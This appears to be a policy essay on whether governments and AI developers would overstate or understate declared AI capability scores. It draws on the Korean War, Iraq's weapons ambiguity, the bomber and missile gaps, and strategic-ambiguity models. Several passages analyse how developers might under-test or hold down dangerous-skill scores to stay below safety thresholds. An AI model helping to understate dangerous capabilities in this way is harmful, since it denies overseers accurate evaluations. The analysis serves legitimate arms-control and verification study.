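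The strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain. If China had entered early and openly, the UN command might have stopped around Pyongyang and left the rest of North Korea alone. Slantchev answers that American aircraft could have destroyed a visible Chinese army, and that Washington might have sent more forces. China gave up some chance of preventing the war so that it would do better if the war came.

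Slantchev acknowledges that the United States may have been impossible to deter by then, in which case China gave up very little by looking weak. Scholars also disagree about whether China's threats were credible and Washington misread them. The case shows that a state may accept looking much weaker than it is. But because China had not agreed to report its troop numbers, the case provides little evidence about whether a state would put a false figure in a formal declaration.

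### Which secrets are worth keeping

States reveal some military advantages and hide others. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied how states treat secret military capabilities during long peacetime rivalries. They found that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace that capability once a rival found a way to defeat it, or if the rival is likely to struggle to counter it.

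*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an earlier article by the same authors, gives two examples. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because the Soviet navy could have made its submarines quieter. After a spy ring told Moscow, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. By contrast, when a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio, which let it prove that Moscow was lying about the airliner. Washington had other ways to gather such information, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a costly change of procedures.

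Green and Long's theory probably favours honesty about general AI scores. A developer that releases a stronger model every few months can soon replace an ability that its rival has learned to counter. A score also reveals much less than a weapon's design does. If US officials learned that a Chinese model solved 87% of hacking tasks, they would know that their networks were in danger but not which flaws the model could find. Similarly, in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that US stealth aircraft worked while spreading false information about how they worked.

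The theory better supports the claim that a state would hide a narrow skill. For example, a model might be unusually good at breaking into one kind of satellite by exploiting a weakness that the satellites' owner could fix in a week if it knew. The state that has the model would have good reason to leave tasks involving those satellites out of its tests, which would slightly lower the model's overall score. The theory therefore predicts small understatements on broad tests of hacking.

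### The loss of deterrence

The main objection is that a strength nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Green and Long compare such a strength to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, though the Soviet government hasn't yet announced it. Holmes (2020), reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, adds that people side with likely winners, so a state that hides its strength may also lose allies. Alarming a rival can even be useful. The United States revealed its F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as part of a strategy of making competitors waste resources, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

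A defender of understatement can reply that the state may reveal its strength later. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies crises in which states might reveal secret capabilities, such as when doing so could replace direct military action or reduce the risk in a test of nerves. A state could declare low scores for years while it builds up its AI, then reveal its actual capability in a crisis. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so neither depends on its AI scores to deter a major attack. Understating would mostly weaken their ability to deter smaller threats, such as cyberattacks.

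The reply is reasonable, but waiting until a crisis to declare high scores would be risky. A rival that has received low scores for five years may think a sudden high one is a bluff. The state would have to prove its claim, perhaps by running its model on tasks that the rival chose, and it might not have time. This risk matters most to a weaker state that expects to need deterrence soon.

A government that wants to understate also needs its companies to cooperate. American developers publish their best results to win customers, so the US government could hardly declare a low score for a model already on sale. Slantchev sees a similar problem for democracies in general, because open debate shows whether their leaders are willing to fight and so makes weakness harder to feign. China's government can put more pressure on its companies, but many of them release models that anyone can download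 and test.

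## The case that the direction cannot be predicted

If Beijing declared a score to Washington, other governments, investors and customers would probably hear of it too. A low score might calm Washington, but it could also drive customers away from Chinese developers and encourage a neighbour that a higher score would have deterred.

Suppose a state has two rivals. Its neighbour will attack its computer networks if it believes the state's hacking score is below 50. A distant power will cut off its chip supply if it believes the score is above 70. The state is safe only if both believe the score is between 50 and 70, so it will want to declare 60 whether its full-effort score is 40 or 85. An outsider who understands the state's motives perfectly still can't tell whether to subtract 20 from the declared score or add 25.

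Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, modelled a similar problem with weapons. A country faces one adversary inclined to attack it if it is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Whether the country stays vague depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. Intelligence matters for AI scores too, since a state that scored 85 can't mislead a rival by declaring 60 if the rival's spies have already seen the true score.

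### Saddam Hussein's two audiences

In the 1990s, Iraq had reasons both to understate and to overstate its weapons. After a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ruled that Iraq could not resume oil exports until it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Saddam Hussein therefore needed UN inspectors to believe that he had none. But he also wanted Iran to suspect that he had kept some. He had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, believed chemical weapons had stopped its offensives, and still saw it as his main enemy.

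The fullest account is *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the report by Charles Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion. The group concluded that Iraq had been essentially free of militarily significant stocks of weapons of mass destruction since the mid-1990s, but that Saddam thought it too dangerous to make this clear. He believed that the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran hesitate.

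Iraq had earlier understated its weapons. It hid its germ weapons programme from inspectors for years, admitted to it in 1995 and destroyed the remaining facilities in 1996. Inspectors left at the end of 1998, and Saddam kept them out until November 2002, when the threat of an American invasion changed his mind. On 7 December, Iraq formally declared that it had no banned weapons. That autumn, Saddam had asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" He told his officers to cooperate completely, and the inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They made Iraq start destroying missiles that flew further than the UN allowed, but they found no stockpiles.

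Other Iraqi behaviour looked suspicious. The army kept moving equipment to protect it from cruise missiles, and security officers hid papers about Saddam's family and about prisoners. Western intelligence services struggled to distinguish these activities from efforts to hide weapons. Saddam also misled his own side. He had hinted to his generals that he had "something in his hand", then shocked them in December 2002 by saying that Iraq had no such weapons. In March 2003, he hinted at a secret weapon again. Even the minister in charge of Iraq's arms industry had begun to wonder whether Saddam was hiding something.

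The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the main motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which Washington wrongly suspected it was developing. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which emphasises fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that Washington mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. The Survey Group found no weapons stocks, though according to PBS, Duelfer had expected to find more.

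The December declaration was roughly accurate about weapons stocks. An American analyst who remembered 1995 would have assumed that Iraq was understating them again, and would have wrongly adjusted the figure upward. The same government that had understated its weapons later encouraged others to overestimate them, after it no longer had them.

It is less certain how deliberate the bluff was. The Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, and one of them said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues instead that both revealing more about past weapons and continuing to deny them made the end of sanctions unlikely, and that Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. On this account, Iraq might have looked almost as evasive even if Iran had not existed. The two explanations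 are compatible, but the second makes Iraq weaker evidence that having several audiences causes ambiguity.

### Why a weak state may prefer doubt

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, worked out when a state gains by leaving others unsure what weapons it has. In their model, a small state decides whether to try to build advanced weapons, and a big power then decides whether to attack it. The small state doesn't know what kind of power it faces. A dove never attacks and a hawk always does, while an opportunist would attack an unarmed state but not an armed one. Inspectors could establish without error whether the small state is armed, but it can refuse to admit them.

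This example uses invented numbers. The small state loses 100 if it is attacked, or only 50 if it has weapons to defend itself. A weapons programme costs 10 and succeeds half the time. If the big power can always see the result, it attacks an unarmed state with probability 0.6 and an armed one with probability 0.2. If it can never see the result, it attacks with probability 0.4 either way. The small state's expected losses are as follows.

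| What the big power sees | No weapons programme | Weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 10 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 50) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 100) = 45 |
| Nothing | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 50) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 100) = 40 |

If the big power sees everything, the small state will build weapons, because building cuts its expected loss from 60 to 45. If the big power sees nothing, the loss is 40 whether the state builds or not. A state without a programme gains most from secrecy, because some opportunists leave it alone in case it is armed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". It works only if small states sometimes build weapons, as they do in equilibrium, because otherwise opportunists would attack every state that refused inspections.

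In Baliga and Sjöström's account, armed states may stay silent because a few leaders are "crazy" and might share their weapons with terrorists. If armed states normally stay silent, a leader who reveals his weapons may look like one of those few, and the big power may attack to be safe. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice minister who warned American scientists that reporting his country's nuclear weapons "may cause the U.S. to act against us". Without this risk, an armed state would seem to do better by showing its weapons, since that would cut the chance of attack from 0.4 to 0.2. If every armed state did so, everyone would know that the silent ones were unarmed.

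The big power can also benefit from the doubt, because it makes the small state less likely to build weapons. This holds only when the weapons are moderately expensive, since a state will build very cheap ones anyway and won't build very expensive ones. By the same reasoning, forcing a weak state to declare an honest AI score might push it to develop AI faster.

Ambiguity doesn't protect a state from a hawk. If the hegemony school is right about the Iraq war, the United States may have been a hawk, and a more convincing declaration might not have saved Saddam.

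Two differences limit how far Baliga and Sjöström's model applies to AI scores. The small state in their model can stay silent, but an agreement to exchange scores would require each state to declare a number. A state that wanted to preserve doubt could still declare 67 without saying how many attempts its AI had. Their model also leaves out prestige and other benefits that a state gets only if others know about its weapons. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if such benefits were large, armed states would not stay silent. Companies can't sell an AI model that nobody knows about, so the argument fits unreleased AI models much better than those on the market.

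### When private companies own the systems

A government that relies on companies for its AI scores has less control over what it declares than Saddam had over what Iraq said about its weapons. Investors and customers reward companies for high scores on general tests. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by critics of the AI race, criticizes a famous venture capital firm for using a graph of the length of tasks AI can complete to argue for more investment in AI. Tests of dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, create the opposite incentive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing their models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound. A low score makes that easier to show, while a high score can lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release.

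Companies sometimes accept stricter controls without proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and misuse controls because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was that capable. A company that wanted to avoid the controls could have tested less thoroughly and reported that it had found no danger.

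A November 2026 proposal could strengthen the incentive to look weak. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is useful but has drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

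Pretraining loss can miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company could therefore give its government a reassuring loss figure and its customers an impressive capability score, and both would be accurate.

The government may not know how far a company has overstated or understated its results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic offered figures on its own research to governments and the public, and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor those figures. But outsiders may be unable to share what they learn. The testing organisation METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D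 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government could perhaps demand to see such evidence, but it would be very unlikely to pass it on to a rival state.

A company's distortion of a test result can also cancel out its government's or add to it. Suppose a model's full-effort hacking score is 87, and a safety rule applies from 80. The company tests half-heartedly and reports 78. A government that wants to deter its rivals adds nine points and declares 87, which is correct, though the government believes it is overstating. A government that wants to calm its rivals subtracts nine and declares 69, which is twice as far below the truth as it intended. Even if a rival's spy learned exactly how the government had changed the company's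 figure, the rival would not know whether the declared score was too high or too low.

### When one direction should prevail

Outsiders can still predict the direction for some declarations, because they can see that one audience matters far more than the others. The table lists conditions they could observe and evidence that would support or undermine each prediction.

| Condition | Likely error in the score | Evidence to look for |
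|---|---|---|
| The score is close to a treaty limit | Too low | Declared scores cluster just under the limit, and retests come out above it |
| A crisis with a rival that exploits weakness | Too high | The score jumps although there is no new model, and the state refuses a retest |
| A crisis with a rival that punishes strength | Too low | Testers cut the computing budget or drop difficult tasks |
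| A developer is about to sell shares | Too high on general tests | Outside testers get lower scores than the developer did, and the gap is widest just before the sale |
| A model is close to the threshold of a safety rule | Too low on dangerous skills | Scores on dangerous skills stop rising while general scores keep going up |

Knowing that a state faces a crisis is not enough to predict whether it will overstate or understate its capabilities. In late 2002, Saddam's most urgent danger was an American invasion, and he responded by opening sites to inspectors and telling his officers that Iraq had no banned weapons. If Iran had been massing troops on the border instead, he would probably have hinted that it did.

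The clustering test would be the most objective, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose the limit is 80 and honest scores are equally likely to fall just below or just above it. If states reported honestly, 17 or more of 20 scores in that range would fall below the limit only about once in 800 times. But two states that each declared one score every six months would need five years to produce 20 scores, and rapidly improving models would not stay near the limit for that long. States would have to declare results for many models or many tests before anyone could use this method.

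Retests could give an answer sooner. If a state declares a score for an unreleased model and the developer later puts the model on sale, a rival can run the same test on the same version. Ten such comparisons might show whether the state tends to overstate or understate, if the rival puts as much effort into testing as the original testers did.

Two of the conditions can also hold at once. A developer might be preparing to sell shares just as its new model approaches a safety threshold. The model's general scores would then probably be too high and its scores for dangerous skills too low. Hacking is both a dangerous skill and something security companies pay for, so the model's hacking score could be wrong in either direction.

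## What the bomber gap and the missile gap show

In the 1950s, the United States could not test Soviet weapons to check what the Soviet Union said about them. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and Western intelligence services had almost no agents who knew about its missiles. American officials twice concluded that the Soviet Union was building far more weapons than it actually was, first long-range bombers and then missiles. In the late 1960s, they underestimated how many weapons it was building. Soviet boasting caused some of these errors, but probably not most of them.

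### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at the Soviet Union's annual Aviation Day display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, new four-engined jet bombers that might be able to reach the United States, in one formation of ten and two of nine. US Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it flew. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the period, reprints this account by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

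Other accounts of the display differ. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later history, apparently the same ten aircraft, probably all the Bisons that existed, flew past in different formations. They looked like at least 20, which implied a total of up to 40. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, counts 29 planes in the display but also puts the number in service at ten. Fred Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed the theory that the planes circled round.

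Formations of ten, nine and nine are equally consistent with 28 planes and with ten planes that passed three times, with one dropping out after the first pass. The Soviet Union had more than ten by the following spring. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) reports that on 26 April 1956 observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears, which were propeller-driven bombers, in the air together.

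The air show seemed to confirm estimates that analysts were already making from other evidence. All the Bisons came from one factory, at Fili in Moscow, where attachés could watch new planes take off. Analysts worked out the factory's floor space from aerial photographs that German pilots had taken during the Second World War. They assumed that it ran two shifts, built planes in batches of ten, and would increase its output along the same predictable "learning curve" as American aircraft makers as production became more efficient. They also assumed that a second factory would open within a few years. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s.

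That was also roughly the number American analysts thought the Soviet Union would need to attack its targets in the United States. Because the two figures agreed, the forecast looked stronger than it was. Fred Kaplan says that analysts accepted evidence that fitted their view of Soviet aims and gave less weight to evidence that did not.

US forecasts of the Soviet heavy bomber fleet rose quickly, then fell. In March 1956, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US* estimated that about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in service, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. By January 1957, the forecast was 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. But in February 1960, the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* put the mid-1960 total at 135 heavy bombers, about a sixth of what analysts had predicted three years earlier.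 The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, and kept about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War.

Photographs from the U-2, an American spy plane, were an early sign that the forecasts were too high. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* dates the first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union to 4 July 1956. The Cold War Museum says that the flights up to 10 July covered nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them, though it adds that this did not prove the Soviet Union had stopped building bombers. Six months later, the forecast for future years went up again. It depended on what analysts believed Soviet leaders wanted by 1960, which photographs of runways in 1956 could not show.

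A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor found better evidence in the Bisons' tail numbers. They knew how Soviet factories numbered their goods and had photographs of some of the planes. The tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Proctor's group concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five and was making only about half as many as the official estimate assumed.

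The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, but a small sample would have been enough. If each batch really contained ten planes and the attachés were equally likely to photograph any of them, the chance that ten different planes would all come from the first half of their batches would be about (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,000.

It is also unclear whether Moscow meant to deceive anyone. Mihalka treats the air show as a deception, but notes that Soviet leaders said little about their bombers afterwards. When the American general Nathan Twining visited in 1956, his hosts flew only seven heavy bombers and took him to an out-of-date engine factory. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, said they showed so few because the Soviet people were peaceful and did not want to boast. Mihalka thinks the Soviets used the visit to try to lower American estimates. If so, the Soviet government played down its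 bomber force a year after exaggerating it.

The CIA recognised in its 1957 estimate on deception that Moscow might want to look weaker or stronger than it was. The CIA doubted that Moscow had tricked it into overestimating the Soviet force of the time, because Moscow had not used easy ways to inflate the figure further.

It also considered whether the whole bomber programme might be a show to mislead Americans about the future. It thought this unlikely too, mainly on the general grounds that the Soviet Union needed a force that could reach the United States, would have to rely on bombers for some years, and would therefore build them. The reasoning was sensible, but it led to a forecast several times too high, because the Soviet Union chose to concentrate on missiles.

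### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American forecasts of a huge Soviet bomber force gave way to forecasts of a huge missile force. Fred Kaplan says that Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in its forecast and kept the figure of 500.

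Khrushchev encouraged the fear. After Sputnik, he said that the Soviet Union had all the rockets it needed. In February 1959, he announced that it had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and that November he claimed to have enough rockets and warheads to wipe any attacker off the face of the earth. He bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. When his son Sergei asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles did not matter so much: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

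*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), an early study of these claims, examined how Soviet leaders tried to deceive the West and exploit strategic weapons for political gain. It compared the actions those leaders threatened with those they could have taken. Mihalka, who takes many of his quotations from Horelick and Rush, sees a longer pattern in Soviet behaviour: "when weak, feigning strength; when strong, feigning parity".

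If that pattern held generally, a state could predict the direction of a rival's misreporting from whether the rival was ahead or behind. Khrushchev's missile claims fit the pattern well, but the Twining visit does not, because the Soviet Union was weak in 1956 and still played down its bombers. Mihalka also admits that he has little direct evidence of a plan to deceive, and mostly infers one by comparing what Soviet leaders said with what they had.

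According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the highest American forecast of Soviet missiles came in December 1957, when analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960, the Intelligence Board expected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief accepted that range but dissented from the forecast for later years, because he thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority". Bird and Bird include a CIA history that compares these forecasts with the number of launchers analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had.

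| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Intelligence Board forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

In June 1961, a new US estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles already on launchers at 50 to 100. In September, analysts cut it to between 10 and 25, which was still too high, and predicted little growth in the next few months.

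Sources differ slightly on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The CIA history lists four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, while the Arms Control Association says the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960. Both could be right if two of the launchers had no missile assigned to them. The sources may also use different criteria for when a launch site is ready. Either way, the forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

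The main technical reason for the small force was that the first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was very large, needed huge support facilities and used a fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for better models. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6 and using it to launch spacecraft. American analysts saw a powerful rocket that worked and assumed the Soviets would build many of them.

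New evidence settled the question in 1961. In August 1960, the first successful mission of CORONA, an American spy satellite programme, had photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. In May 1961, the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, that the missile force barely existed and Khrushchev was bluffing. Analysts did not accept this on his word alone, but over the summer better satellite pictures showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites, and the September estimate followed.

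### Boasting, secrecy and self-interest

Khrushchev's boasts had some influence on American analysts. In June 1959, a CIA paper accepted as fact his claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. The boasts also made it harder for anyone in Washington to argue that the Soviet ICBM force was tiny.

But Khrushchev's claims cannot explain most of the error. The missile forecasts fell between 1957 and 1960, while his claims grew bolder. American forecasts of the Soviet bomber force were also several times too high, even though Soviet leaders had hardly boasted about it.

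Secrecy probably mattered more. By April 1960, American analysts had assessed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be deploying ICBMs. They could confirm only the test range, rated four places as possible and could not decide about 12 others. They rated the rest doubtful or worse. These results did not show that there were very few missiles, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the country. The CIA explains that its analysts did not think they could treat a lack of firm evidence for missiles as evidence that there were none.

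They had some reason to be suspicious. Roland Inlow, a senior missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find signs of such an effort. The Soviet Union was also testing ICBMs less often than expected. In November 1958, after ten tests, a panel of experts advising the CIA had predicted another 20 to 30 by the following July. By August, it had seen 15. The panel decided there was no crash programme, but still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

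Some Americans also gained from high figures. High estimates of Soviet bombers or missiles helped the US Air Force argue for a larger force of its own. Officers who thought the CIA was counting too few Soviet missile tests shared that view with others, and Thomas Lanphier passed it to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who planned to run for president. Lanphier was a former Symington aide who now worked for Convair, the company that made the American Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy, who won the Democratic nomination, told voters in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

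Disagreements within the US government suggest how much these interests may have mattered. In June 1961, the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had at least 120 ICBMs on launchers, while the Army and Navy said "a few", although the services had largely the same evidence. The Army and Navy were much closer to the truth, but they also had an interest in the estimate, since they competed with the Air Force for money and a smaller Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's case.

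British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and heard the same Soviet boasts, but their ICBM estimates were more accurate. They did worse on medium-range missiles, so they were not simply better at estimating. The difference seems to have come from what analysts in each country assumed about Soviet plans. Secrecy made a very large error possible, and American assumptions and interests strongly influenced whether it was an overestimate or an underestimate.

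### What a rival could build and what it will build

The missile gap also arose because American officials compared the number of missiles the United States planned to have (24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961) with the number the Soviet Union could have if it used its factories fully. A forecast of what a country could build will nearly always exceed what it does build, because governments run short of money, meet technical problems and have other priorities.

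Analysts understood the difference between what the Soviet Union could build and what it would build. The CIA bomber estimate of March 1956 stressed that the Soviet Union could reach the estimated figures and probably would, but that this was not a confident prediction. Politicians tended to leave out such warnings when they used the figures. In 1959, the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future".

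His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that for the first time he had an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably do. The new figures were lower, and many senators suspected a trick. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a Senate hearing that month, asked why the administration had changed the basis for its estimates. The CIA director, Allen Dulles, answered that his agency now had better evidence about Soviet plans.

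The new yardstick was an improvement, but it still produced the forecast of 140 to 200 missiles. The United States Intelligence Board had no direct knowledge of Soviet plans, so it inferred them partly from its own judgement of what the missiles would be for. It calculated that with 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Soviet Union could be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases. It saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build so many, so it forecast a smaller force that would still be a strong deterrent.

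### Why Eisenhower could not publish what he knew

President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that either gap existed, but much of his evidence came from secret flights. Publishing the photographs would have forced him to admit that American planes were violating Soviet airspace, and it would have shown Moscow how good the cameras were and which bases to hide. When the CIA lowered its estimate of Bison production in late 1956, it could not tell most of Congress why.

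Dulles had the same difficulty at the Senate hearing in January 1960. He said about a fifth of Soviet ICBM tests had failed after launch, but when Symington pressed him about other failures, he replied that the sources were highly sensitive. If a government learned from a spy that a rival's AI score was false, it would also struggle to correct the score in public without endangering the spy.

Eisenhower may also have known less about the missiles than later accounts suggest. Mihalka says U-2 flights had shown the Eisenhower administration that the Soviet Union was not deploying many SS-6s. But according to Bird and Bird, the flights never settled how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed. Their account is more convincing, because in August 1960 the CIA still expected 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he could not have proved it false.

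Eisenhower lost his best source of intelligence in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot. The flight had taken place partly because of the political argument at home, and its targets included suspected missile sites. The U-2 flights were no longer secret, but Eisenhower had to end them before he could learn from them whether the missile gap was real.

### When the estimates ran too low

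After 1961, the United States could use satellites to count Soviet launchers fairly accurately, but forecasts remained difficult. Between 1965 and 1970, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 224 to 1,440, about 45% a year, and overtook the American total. American officials had not expected this. In 1965, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that he saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a strategic force as large as America's.

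In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most forecasts had been too low, and the real number was often above the top of the forecast range. Wohlstetter argued that this undermined the common belief that the United States had driven an arms race by exaggerating Soviet strength and building weapons in response.

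His critics objected to his choice of forecasts. By starting in 1962, he left out the missile gap, the largest overestimate of all. He also counted bombers and missiles but not defences against missiles, which American officials had tended to overestimate. The second objection has good support. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union built a line of defensive missile sites that Americans named after Tallinn, and some US analysts thought it could stop ICBMs. By 1968, according to Mihalka, most American intelligence officials had concluded that it was meant to shoot down aircraft. Soviet officers had helped create the confusion by claiming that their country had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight.

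Wohlstetter was right about the forecasts he examined, but those forecasts do not show that American intelligence was generally biased towards low figures. American officials overestimated Soviet missiles before 1961 and underestimated them a few years later. While the missile forecasts were too low, some officials overestimated Soviet missile defences. Anyone who had learned from the missile gap to cut every forecast would have made the later underestimates worse.

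The forecasts were too low mainly because American forecasters misjudged how long the Soviet Union would keep building, not because Soviet leaders understated their strength. In public, Soviet leaders of the later 1960s disputed American claims to be ahead, and they exaggerated some of their new weapons. They did not announce how many missiles they planned to build, but the United States could watch the launch sites going up.

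### What the bluff cost

Khrushchev seems to have gained little from the bluff. In November 1958, he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms over Berlin. American forecasts of Soviet missiles were then close to their highest, so the crisis is a good test of whether looking strong won better terms. The NATO countries held together, and he let the deadline pass. The boasts may have made Washington more cautious in ways that left no record, but they won no clear concession to set against the harm they did.

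Those consequences came in the autumn of 1961, during another crisis over Berlin. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop revealed its main conclusion. In October, Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, said publicly that after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Soviet leaders then made more modest claims. In January 1962, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, said he was willing to treat the two sides as equal.

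Mihalka argues that the exposure helped push Khrushchev into a more dangerous deception. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles that could not reach the United States from home but could from Cuba, so he secretly sent some there. On 11 September 1962, three days after the first ship carrying them reached Cuba, the Soviet news agency Tass announced that the Soviet Union had no need to place such weapons in another country. Khrushchev, who had earlier claimed missiles he didn't have, was now denying real ones, and this second deception brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

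The missile gap also cost the United States money. After Sputnik, it started or sped up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once, and the fear of falling behind helped Kennedy argue for more. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. The Soviet Union faced a rival with more missiles throughout this period and then had to catch up.

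Khrushchev's exaggerations probably made the American programme somewhat larger and faster, but they did not create it, and it is hard to say how much of this build-up they caused. Sputnik and the ICBM test were real achievements and would have alarmed Washington even if he had said nothing. Kennedy also went on building missiles after September 1961, when he knew that the United States was well ahead. To the extent that the exaggerations did add to the build-up, Khrushchev alarmed his rival into building more, as the bluffer did in the earlier bargaining example.

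### Where the comparison with declared scores fails

The bomber gap and the missile gap are limited evidence about declared AI scores, because the false figures were American estimates of Soviet forces. The Soviet Union never formally declared how many bombers or missiles it had. The figures are therefore more like today's official American estimates of Chinese AI models than like the tonnages Germany reported for its battleships.

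Khrushchev avoided giving a total. In 1960, an official Soviet reply to American estimates answered the question of how many rockets the country had with "Enough!" Even a count of four launchers could not disprove that. A government that had to declare a percentage on an agreed test would have less room to be vague, and it might be more careful if it expected its rival to learn the truth. The episode shows that a weak state may want to look strong, but it does not show that such a state would put a false number in a formal document.

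Test scores also measure only systems that already exist, and the largest American errors were about the future. Even an honest score of 87 on a hacking test would be little help in predicting how good the next model will be. The United States might receive accurate declarations from China and still misjudge where Chinese AI would stand three years later. In the late 1960s, it counted Soviet launchers correctly but misjudged how the build-up would proceed.

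The mistaken belief in a missile gap disappeared within about a year once satellites could photograph the whole Soviet Union. No photograph would show how capable an unreleased AI model is, so an error about its capability could last longer.

One of these differences is a reason to want declarations even if they are inflated. Suppose an agreement had required Khrushchev to state how many ICBMs he had on launchers in mid-1961, and he had claimed 50 instead of four. He would have overstated his force more than twelvefold, but if Washington had believed him, its estimate would still have become more accurate, because the Intelligence Board had forecast 140 to 200 for that date.

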